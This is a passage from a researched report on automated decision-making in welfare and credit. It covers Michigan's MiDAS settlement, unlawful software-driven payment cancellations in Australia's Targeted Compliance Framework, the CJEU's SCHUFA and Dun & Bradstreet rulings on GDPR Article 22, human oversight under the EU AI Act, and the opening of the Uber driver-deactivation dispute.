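By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million that it had wrongly taken from people whose fraud findings it had since reversed. Compensation came from the $20 million Bauserman settlement, which the Court of Claims approved on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement used public money, which the legislature had set aside in September 2022, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Courts ordered none of the officials to pay damages, though Moffett-Massey lost her post as director in January 2017 and moved to "special projects". Any money the suppliers paid in the Cahoo settlement was separate.

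More than 3,000 people shared the $20 million, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers). That is less than $6,700 each on average, before legal fees. The agency had reversed almost 44,000 findings, so most of the people it wrongly accused got no share. The six-month deadline, which had already excluded Williams, is probably part of the reason. The judge praised the lawyers for a settlement of "100 percent" or better for those they could represent within the Supreme Court's limits. Payments were due in the first quarter of 2024, eight to ten years after most of the fraud findings.

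## Australia's job-seeker penalties, where an officer records a failure and the computer cancels the payment

Under Robodebt and MiDAS, many people were accused without an employee looking at their case. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia has used to penalise job seekers since July 2018, a public servant investigated before a payment ended, but hundreds of cancellations were still unlawful. The framework applies to people on unemployment benefit and some related payments, who must meet "mutual obligations" in return, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. In this hybrid system, an officer decides whether somebody who failed to meet an obligation had a reasonable excuse, and software cancels the payment.

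In April 2022, parliament changed "must" to "may" in the section of the law that governs these cancellations. Officers now had a choice about the penalty, but nobody changed the software.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, pays the benefits and applies the financial penalties. Private employment providers contracted by the government draw up people's job plans, help them find work and report them when they do not comply. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review the department commissioned, describes the IT system that connects them as "predominately automated".

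The main sources on how the system works in practice are two reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The first is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in August. The second, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), followed in December. Together they describe this path to a cancellation:

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
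|---|---|---|
| Missed obligation | A demerit point, unless there was a valid reason | Provider |
| Three demerits | An interview about whether the person can meet the requirements | Provider |
| Five demerits | A second assessment; anyone found capable enters the "Penalty Zone" | Services Australia officer |
| Failure in the Penalty Zone | Immediate suspension of the payment | Software, on the provider's report |
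| Investigation | A finding on whether there was a reasonable excuse | Services Australia officer |
| Third failure recorded | Cancellation of the payment | Software |

The first failure in the Penalty Zone costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person must wait four weeks and reapply. A person leaves the zone after three months without a failure. In 2025, most recipients got between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

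Payments are rarely cancelled for repeated failures, but suspensions are routine. According to Deloitte, about 195,000 people, or roughly 30 per cent of those with obligations, had a payment suspended in the last quarter of 2024. They normally get the money later if they comply.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, officers investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900. The most common reasons were that the person had been ill or had misunderstood the requirement, for instance by turning up on the wrong day. The Queensland officials who check camera images reject a smaller share, but they see only cases that somebody has already confirmed.

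However, the officers' check comes after the suspension. People outside the Penalty Zone get five working days to explain themselves before their payment stops, while those inside it lose their payment immediately and have to argue their case without it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers this unfair and infers from the rejection rate that many suspensions were inappropriate.

The check also depends on what people disclose about themselves. Between July and September 2024, officers found that 51 per cent of the people they assessed after a fifth demerit could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In most of these cases, the person had disclosed something new. Investigators who reviewed officers' interviews found that the providers' background notes were often too generic to help. Someone who doesn't mention a mental illness to an unfamiliar officer on the phone may therefore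 enter the Penalty Zone, and nobody can appeal against that assessment.

### The choice that officers never made

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 deals with people who persistently fail to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, it said that the department's secretary, in practice an officer at Services Australia, "must" reduce or cancel their payment. Software that cancelled a payment as soon as an officer recorded a third failure was therefore doing what the law required.

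Since 8 April 2022, the section has used the word "may", so an officer who rejects a person's excuse must also decide whether cancellation is the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gives the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. That is still a failure, but an officer might reasonably think it does not justify a month without income.

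The software cancelled a job seeker's payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and continued it if the officer recorded a reasonable excuse. An officer who thought cancellation was too harsh could apparently prevent it only by accepting an excuse they did not believe.

The software was one obstacle, but the officers also did not consider the further question. The two agencies told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that they had not changed their policies, procedures or automated system in response to the amendment. An extra button might have achieved little if nobody had explained to officers when to use it.

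Bovens and Zouridis found that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to system designers. In Australia, neither group could exercise it. The designers had built the system for a law that required cancellation, and when parliament later gave officers discretion, the old code prevented them from using it. Dutch officers who confirm speeding offences can't change the penalty either, but Dutch law doesn't give them that choice.

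Between the amendment and July 2024, the agencies unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. First Nations people were 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of the people using providers' services over roughly the same period. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

An officer had concluded in each case that the person had no reasonable excuse, so these were not necessarily false positives. Some people might have lost their payments even after proper consideration, but all of them lost the chance for somebody to decide that they should keep the money.

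The secretary stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but another 45 people later lost their payments automatically under section 42AM, which applies to people who do not contact employment services again within four weeks of being told to. The secretary paused those cancellations too, on 24 September. Deloitte counts 45 cancellations between October and December. If these are the same cases, as seems likely, the software was still cancelling payments after the secretary had ordered a halt to both kinds.

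### How the agencies missed the change

The department had asked for the amendment. Its policy team wanted the law to fit existing practice better, for example by making it easier to restore a payment when an excuse arrived shortly after the cancellation. The team assumed the department's lawyers knew how far the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed the team understood what the new wording meant. The bill's explanatory memorandum repeated the team's belief that processes would stay the same. The department later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

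Services Australia came close to discovering the problem. When it received a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. The department wrote afterwards that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia would not be affected. Services Australia raised no further concerns and had no record of how it had reached its own view. The bill went to parliament a month later.

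Once the law was in force, the checks that might have revealed the fault relied on the same assumption. The department tested new versions of the software against its business rules, but could not show that it had tested them against the legislation. Services Australia's quality-control staff checked whether decisions were supported by law, but because the agency believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, a cancellation that followed the usual process would probably have passed. Checking more cases would not have helped, because the reviewers were applying a mistaken standard.

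External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepts that it is unclear whether the department should have stopped as soon as it learned of the risk, but thinks it had no good reason to wait once it had the draft advice. Because the department carried on, job seekers bore the risk that it was acting unlawfully.

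The department was also slow to tell anyone. It informed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024 and published a short note with its quarterly statistics the next day. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation. People whose payments had already been cancelled did not hear from the department about a review until June.

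Parliament had tried to guard against problems of this kind. The 2022 law required the secretary to issue a digital protections framework, binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. A draft included quality assurance of technological processes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations worked on the framework in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it to fit the government's wider response to the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman responded that the secretary could have issued the rules and revised them later. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 but had not issued a final version by late October, more than four years after the law took effect.

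### Deloitte's review of the IT system

The cancellations were one of several faults. The department had known since April 2020 that the software kept some people in the Penalty Zone too long. That error and a similar one affected 1,165 people, and the repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. A fourth error, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before anyone had completed the required assessment.

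Deloitte finished its review in June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte concluded that the system had become increasingly unstable, and could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. Deloitte also found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law. Its work was an advisory review, not a formal audit or a legal opinion, and relied partly on information from the department that it did not verify. But the department had little reason to make its own system look worse than it was, and the Ombudsman's separate investigation was consistent with Deloitte's findings.

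The framework is therefore harder to fix than the wording of section 42AF(2) alone suggests. Giving officers a real choice about cancellation helps a person wrongly placed in the Penalty Zone only if the officer can see that the earlier steps were wrong.

### Section 6A and the secretary's deemed decisions

Section 6A of the same Act lets the secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. Each cancellation was therefore legally the secretary's decision, even though no officer chose to make it and the secretary had probably never heard of the person affected.

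Without section 6A, an agency might argue that there was no decision to challenge because nobody had made one. The section prevents that argument and identifies an office-holder who is accountable for the decision. An affected person could ask for a review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that had set aside Robodebt debts.

But the rule did not make the cancellations lawful. It treated the secretary as the decision-maker, and the new wording required the decision-maker to consider whether cancellation suited the person. Neither the secretary nor the officer had done this, and the program only checked what the officer had recorded.

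It is less clear whether a program could lawfully have weighed the person's circumstances itself. In guidance quoted in the August report, the Ombudsman tells agencies that the courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every discretion personally, and advises them not to automate discretion without independent legal advice. Section 6A allows a computer to "make" a decision, so if the software had exercised discretion, the government could have argued that parliament had accepted this. That argument was not available because the software followed a fixed rule.

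Section 6A also did not help people find out what had gone wrong. The standard letter said that Services Australia had cancelled the payment because the person had no reasonable excuse. It gave no further explanation and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. It did not say that an officer was supposed to consider a second question, so people would naturally argue about the excuse, which the officer had already rejected. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also watched recordings of four investigations and found that in one the officer had not offered a review.

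The secretary eventually had to explain the cancellations to a Senate committee in February 2025 and to the Ombudsman, so the system had what Bovens calls an actor and a forum. But the secretary could explain only how the system had treated everyone, and could not give reasons for any particular cancellation because there were none.

### The providers behind the reports

Section 6A does not address the quality of the information that reaches the computer, much of which comes from providers. All 964 people had a provider when they lost their payments. A provider is supposed to help a person find work while policing their behaviour, and the demerits it gives can put that person in the Penalty Zone long before an officer investigates a failure there. Deloitte cites an ACOSS analysis that found provider-led services had initiated more than 85 per cent of all compliance actions.

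The department reviewed demerits and similar events from July 2022 to July 2024 and removed nearly one in five. But it could not tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman how many provider decisions people had challenged, or the outcomes of their complaints. It first said it had an application that alerted staff to suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits, but later corrected this, saying the application was unfinished.

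Over the same two years, the department put one provider on a performance improvement plan and issued 11 warning notices. It also asked providers 85 times to explain inappropriate use of the framework, but only began doing so in May 2024. Where it lacked the data to judge an aspect of a provider's work, its rules required a rating of "moderate". These figures show that the department was correcting individual reports without reliably using them to find out who was making the mistakes. They do not identify which providers were careless, since a demerit may have been removed because of information that the person gave only later.

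### Repayment and compensation

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations in August 2025. The secretary promised in the department's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) not to resume cancellations or reductions until the process was demonstrably lawful. The department had already paused these penalties across the framework. In a letter quoted by AAP, Natalie James, then secretary, told the Ombudsman that the department was bringing legal, policy and operational considerations together in its system.

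The department had also begun to compensate the 964 people. Staff reviewed each file and asked whether the person would have kept the payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. If so, the person received at least the benefit they had missed. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had been paid a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit. People who were turned down could send in more information, and 54 did.

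The department reasoned that the compensation scheme covers only actual loss, and that a person whose payment would have ended anyway had lost nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had cancelled the payment unlawfully in every case, and people had gone without food or rent money regardless of what a lawful decision might have been. After a delay of up to three years, the department was asking them to find old evidence to correct its own error. They also had to claim separately for other losses, such as penalties for unpaid bills.

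Another difficulty with the department's test is that staff had to reconstruct a judgement nobody had made, using records from officers who had no reason to collect the relevant facts. An officer in 2022 who asked only whether someone had an excuse for missing an appointment might never have learned that cancelling the payment would leave that person homeless.

A second compensation round began in October 2026 and could be much larger. It covers several other kinds of cancellation, including those under section 42AM. The software had counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two fewer days to respond. According to a *Guardian* analysis cited in the Ombudsman's December report, these unlawful cancellations affected more than 300,000 people.

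The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that the department emails people in this group who seem likely to be eligible and asks them to apply. It does not review every file and pay those who qualify. A written statement is usually enough to claim the missing benefit. Claims for up to A$250 in other losses need little evidence, but larger claims need more. Compensation can cover a psychiatric illness, but not stress or humiliation alone.

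Under the new procedure, people can claim all their losses at once, which addresses one of the Ombudsman's criticisms. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also acknowledges in its *Principles of compensation* that it was "at fault". But people still have to read the email, decide that it is genuine and fill in a form. Many of them lost their payments because they had not responded to an earlier message, so a procedure that depends on a reply may miss some of those with the strongest claims.

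### Which penalties had resumed by late 2026

In December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million to repair the Targeted Compliance Framework, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promised that people would consider a job seeker's circumstances in full, including risks such as homelessness and domestic violence, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment because the job seeker had not met their obligations. The department also promised to remove automation "where required by law".

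The cancellations at the centre of the Ombudsman's investigation were still on hold a year later. In August 2026, James's successor, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that section 42AF(2) would remain paused until safeguards for human decision-making were in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027.

From 26 October 2026, the department can again use two other powers. It can suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and it can cancel payments under section 42AM when someone does not reconnect within four weeks. Brookes reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026) that the department pointed to "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training.

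Welfare groups on the department's own reference group for the framework opposed the decision. In a joint statement published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026), *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, they argue that the department has not shown how it will prevent unlawful decisions, and that callers to its helpline routinely wait more than three hours. They also say that the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause, under the rules that have now returned.

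In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre also says that the resumed cancellations can happen "without human oversight". Duggan's statement does not directly contradict this, because it discusses enhanced human decision-making only for the provisions that are still paused. If the centre is right, the department has restored the automatic penalty that affected the most people and is keeping its new decision-makers for the rarer one. That could be lawful if section 42AM leaves no discretion once the four weeks are over. Someone who missed the deadline while in hospital would then depend on a review after the payment had stopped.

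## The SCHUFA judgment and when a score counts as the decision

Section 6A of the Australian Act treats a computer's output as the decision of an official who may never have heard of the case. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached almost the opposite result, ruling that a credit score can itself be the decision, even if a bank has the formal authority to grant or refuse the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness for lenders. The provision at issue, Article 22 of the GDPR, also applies when an agency cuts somebody's benefits or a company closes their account.

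### What Article 22 prohibits

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions that must all be met before Article 22 applies:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to assess or predict something about a person.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

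A fine clearly has legal effects. Losing an account that provides somebody's income would probably be similarly significant.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. An organisation may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The state doesn't impose fines under a contract with the person, so a public body that wants to automate penalties will normally need a law.

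Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. The CJEU held that these must include the same three rights, along with steps to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. A country that authorises an automatic fine must therefore let people bring in a human, though this can happen after the fine is issued. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

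Spain's automatic infringement notices offer something similar, because an inspector has to report on an employer's objections to the facts. But the GDPR protects only human beings, so an employer that is a limited company cannot rely on Article 22.

### The refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

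The Wiesbaden court worried that, if SCHUFA was right, OQ would have a right to an explanation of her score but no way to enforce it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, because it had not made a decision. The bank had made one and would have to explain it, but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in her protection and that organisations could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

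The Court of Justice closed the gap by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It could then easily find that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically. The judges did not examine how carefully bank employees considered each application. They looked at the banks' conduct only to determine whether the score significantly affected OQ. On this point, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

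The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Having an employee make the final decision does not by itself take the score outside Article 22.

This did not make SCHUFA's business unlawful. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. It had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated how companies used scores but not how an agency calculated them.

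### More responsibility for the producer of the score

Ruth Boardman, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency needs one of the three exceptions to produce such a score, and it must offer the safeguards, including a human who can intervene.

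This helps somebody with a wrong score. The agency can correct its own calculation, while a bank employee can only reconsider the loan application. If the agency corrects the data, the person also avoids having the same argument with the next bank.

However, Article 22 usually does not cover a supplier that builds a scoring program and leaves an agency to run it. The article applies to the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. SCHUFA was a controller because it calculated scores as part of its own business. FAST, which configured MiDAS for Michigan's unemployment agency, would probably have fallen outside a rule like this, even though it had far more influence on the fraud findings than most of the agency's staff.

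The ruling does not excuse the lender either. If a bank's computer refuses everyone below a certain score, the refusal may be a second automated decision, and the bank would need its own exception for it.

### How much reliance is enough

The judgment sets no threshold for "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks did, so whether the score counted as a decision depended on a finding of fact. "Almost all cases" was enough, but it is hard to say whether 70 per cent of cases would be.

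A high rate of agreement with a score can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the cases. An official who follows a fraud score in 95 of 100 cases might have read every file and concluded that the score was usually right, or she might have signed 95 letters without opening a file. The CJEU looked at what happened to people with low scores, and a court following that approach could treat her the same way in either situation. This makes sense if the aim is to regulate influential scores, but it gives an organisation little credit for careful review if its reviewers usually agree with accurate software.

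Some systems are clearly on the other side of the line. Queensland's reviewers reject almost 96 per cent of what the camera software flags, so nobody could sensibly argue that they draw strongly on a flag. Other cases are harder:

- **One organisation does everything.** The CJEU emphasised that three parties were involved. If a benefits agency scores its own claimants and its own official decides, the agency has all the information needed for an explanation, and the gap that worried the judges does not arise. The danger of circumvention does. Many public bodies run their own tools, so this may be the most important open point for penalties.
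- **The score leads only to an investigation.** A flag in Spain's anti-fraud tool can bring an inspector to a self-employed bar owner's door. The inspection is unwelcome, but it may not affect the owner as significantly as a refused loan or a fine.
- **Customers use the same score differently.** One bank may refuse everybody with a low score while another treats it as one factor among many. The legal status of an identical calculation then depends on the behaviour of companies that the producer does not control.

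Courts will probably have to settle these questions case by case, using records that the organisations hold.

### What the producer has to explain

If a score is an automated decision, the person scored can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses how much information they must be given.

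A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her an unreliable payer in an automated assessment. Yet the information the agency gave her showed that she had very good credit. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. She went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores calculated over a year, so that she could check whether this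 information was true.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement by itself. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

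Suppose the agency tells a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of six months. If she moved there three years ago, she knows what to correct. Most people would find the formula less helpful. But this kind of explanation can be accurate and nearly useless, such as when the customer learns that she would have passed had she been ten years older. It also cannot show her whether the score is systematically wrong for people like her.

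Companies cannot withhold the explanation just by calling their method a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against the person's rights. Austrian law had generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR did not allow this, more than five years after the ruling in CK's favour.

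### How other rules draw the line

Article 22 applies only if a decision is solely automated. Germany, France and the United Kingdom have each added to or replaced this test. The EU's AI Act regulates some systems whether or not a human makes the decision.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Contract, law or consent, plus safeguards |
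| Germany, section 35a | Fully automated administrative acts | Legal permission and no discretion |
| France, 2018 ruling | Administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm | The authority must control and be able to explain the algorithm |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including those that only recommend | A design that people can effectively oversee |

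Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does not let an authority automate a decision that involves discretion. Under such a rule, the company registry in the opening example could not automate its fines, because the law lets it reduce a fine for a good reason. That protects the owner of the bakery better than a right to object would. However, a legislature that wants automation can abolish the discretion, much as the Netherlands did for traffic fines in 1990. When German authorities may lawfully automate a decision, they must still consider relevant facts that a person raises and the software would miss.

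In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law adapting French data protection rules to the GDPR and accepted automated administrative decisions on several conditions. The authority must tell people that an algorithm was used, and a human must consider any administrative appeal. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

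This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. An authority could apparently train a system on past cases, test it, freeze it and approve each new version, but it would have difficulty explaining the system's results in the detail the Council requires. France is also stricter than the CJEU about secrecy. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it is not allowed to base a decision solely on that algorithm.

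The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 it had kept after leaving the EU. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The Act is also more explicit about when a decision is based solely on automated processing. There must be "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what counts. Those regulations could bring clarity, but they could also allow a government to approve a superficial check.

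The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should take an active part, have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation, and consider additional factors as well as the system's input. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally be solely automated. This works better than "draws strongly" for the official who agrees 95 times out of 100, because evidence of her work can distinguish her from someone who only signs letters.

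### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include many systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and systems that employers use to evaluate or dismiss workers. The article applies whether the system issues the decision or only recommends it.

Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a risk the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. A separate article requires operating bodies to choose overseers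 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A supplier might respond to the provision on automation bias by showing a warning, training staff, or displaying the evidence before the recommendation. The article does not prescribe any of these measures or require proof that overseers catch a certain share of errors. A person can know about automation bias and still be affected by it, so awareness is a modest goal. Experiments and office records are needed to assess how well such measures work.

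The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap because it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging formula, the cancellation software in Australia's job-seeker system and Spain's late-registration notices would probably fall outside the definition. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and could cover them if they affected individuals in the EU.

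### What the digital omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two "omnibus" regulations, each amending several laws, to simplify the EU's digital rules. By December 2026 the one on AI was in force, while the one on data protection was still a proposal.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, employment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The regulation appeared in the official journal nine days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

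If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Other systems have no such deadline, so a company could indefinitely keep using an old tool to rate its workers without complying with Article 14, provided the tool's design never changed significantly.

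The regulation also weakened a general duty on staff training. Suppliers and operating bodies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. A separate requirement to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence is also delayed until at least December 2027.

The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to describe automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions would have looked much the same, but the existing wording matters because the CJEU relied on it when it interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition.

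The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, did not accept the whole change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to keep the article's structure. A later draft negotiating mandate from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble kept another of the Commission's ideas, that a company could automate a decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

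That would matter most in the private sector. A person can now argue that an automated decision was unnecessary because an employee could easily have looked at the case. Under the June text, this argument would no longer be enough. The company would still have to offer human intervention afterwards and choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must also adopt a position before the two can negotiate a final text. The campaign group noyb reports in *Ranking* that it analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions tabled in the Parliament. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore still has the wording that the CJEU interpreted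 in SCHUFA.

Another part of the proposal could affect the right to an explanation. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says that organisations could refuse or charge for requests for personal data that they judge abusive. CK's case began with a request for personal data. The effect would depend largely on how regulators and courts distinguished abusive requests from inconvenient ones.

### Whether the test invites token review

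The word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. They fear that an organisation can avoid the article by adding a person who changes nothing. An organisation that fully automates a penalty needs a legal exception and has to provide safeguards, but if an employee approves the same penalty, the organisation can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

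Such approval can take little time. At 30 seconds each, approving Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters would have taken about 167 hours, so fewer than five full-time employees could have approved them all. They could not have checked anybody's payslips in that time, but each debt would formally have had a human decision-maker.

Defenders of the test reply that the law already excludes token approval. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Their standard for reviewers is much the same as the British regulator's. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its basic principles, so they should keep evidence of what their reviewers do. After SCHUFA, an organisation that relies heavily on somebody else's score cannot remove that score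 from Article 22 by having an employee sign the result.

Keeping some limit is also practical, because software contributes to nearly every decision a large agency makes, if only by retrieving a file or adding up a sum. Prohibiting all such decisions would be unworkable, and lawmakers would soon have to add many exceptions.

This reply is convincing as an interpretation of the law but weaker on enforcement, because the person who receives a penalty usually sees only a name at the bottom of a letter. The body operating the system knows how long the reviewer spent on the case and how often reviewers override the software, but it may have no reason to disclose this. Drivers who challenged Uber over deactivated accounts had to go to court to dispute whether its employees had really made the decisions.

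Lawmakers could reduce the incentive for token review by giving people some of the same rights whether or not a human was involved. Article 86 of the AI Act does this to a limited extent. A person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III can ask the operating body to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. The right does not cover simple rule-based software, and it does not entitle the person to have the decision changed.

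## Uber's driver deactivations and the dispute over whether a human decided

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber get their passengers through its app, so when Uber blocks a driver's account, which it calls deactivation, the driver earns nothing through the company until the block ends. Uber relies on its contract to do this, and a driver who objects must persuade the company or sue it. A public body, by contrast, normally needs a law to take away someone's income, and a tribunal can usually reverse the decision.

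Several drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They claimed that software had ended their contracts, while Uber maintained that its employees had made the decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, so much of the case depended on whether employees had actually made them, and Uber held almost all the evidence.

### From a fraud signal or a low rating to a blocked account

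Uber used software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives two examples of suspicious behaviour, which are taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Such signals call for further investigation because they can have innocent explanations. For example, a driver may take a longer route to avoid a closed road.

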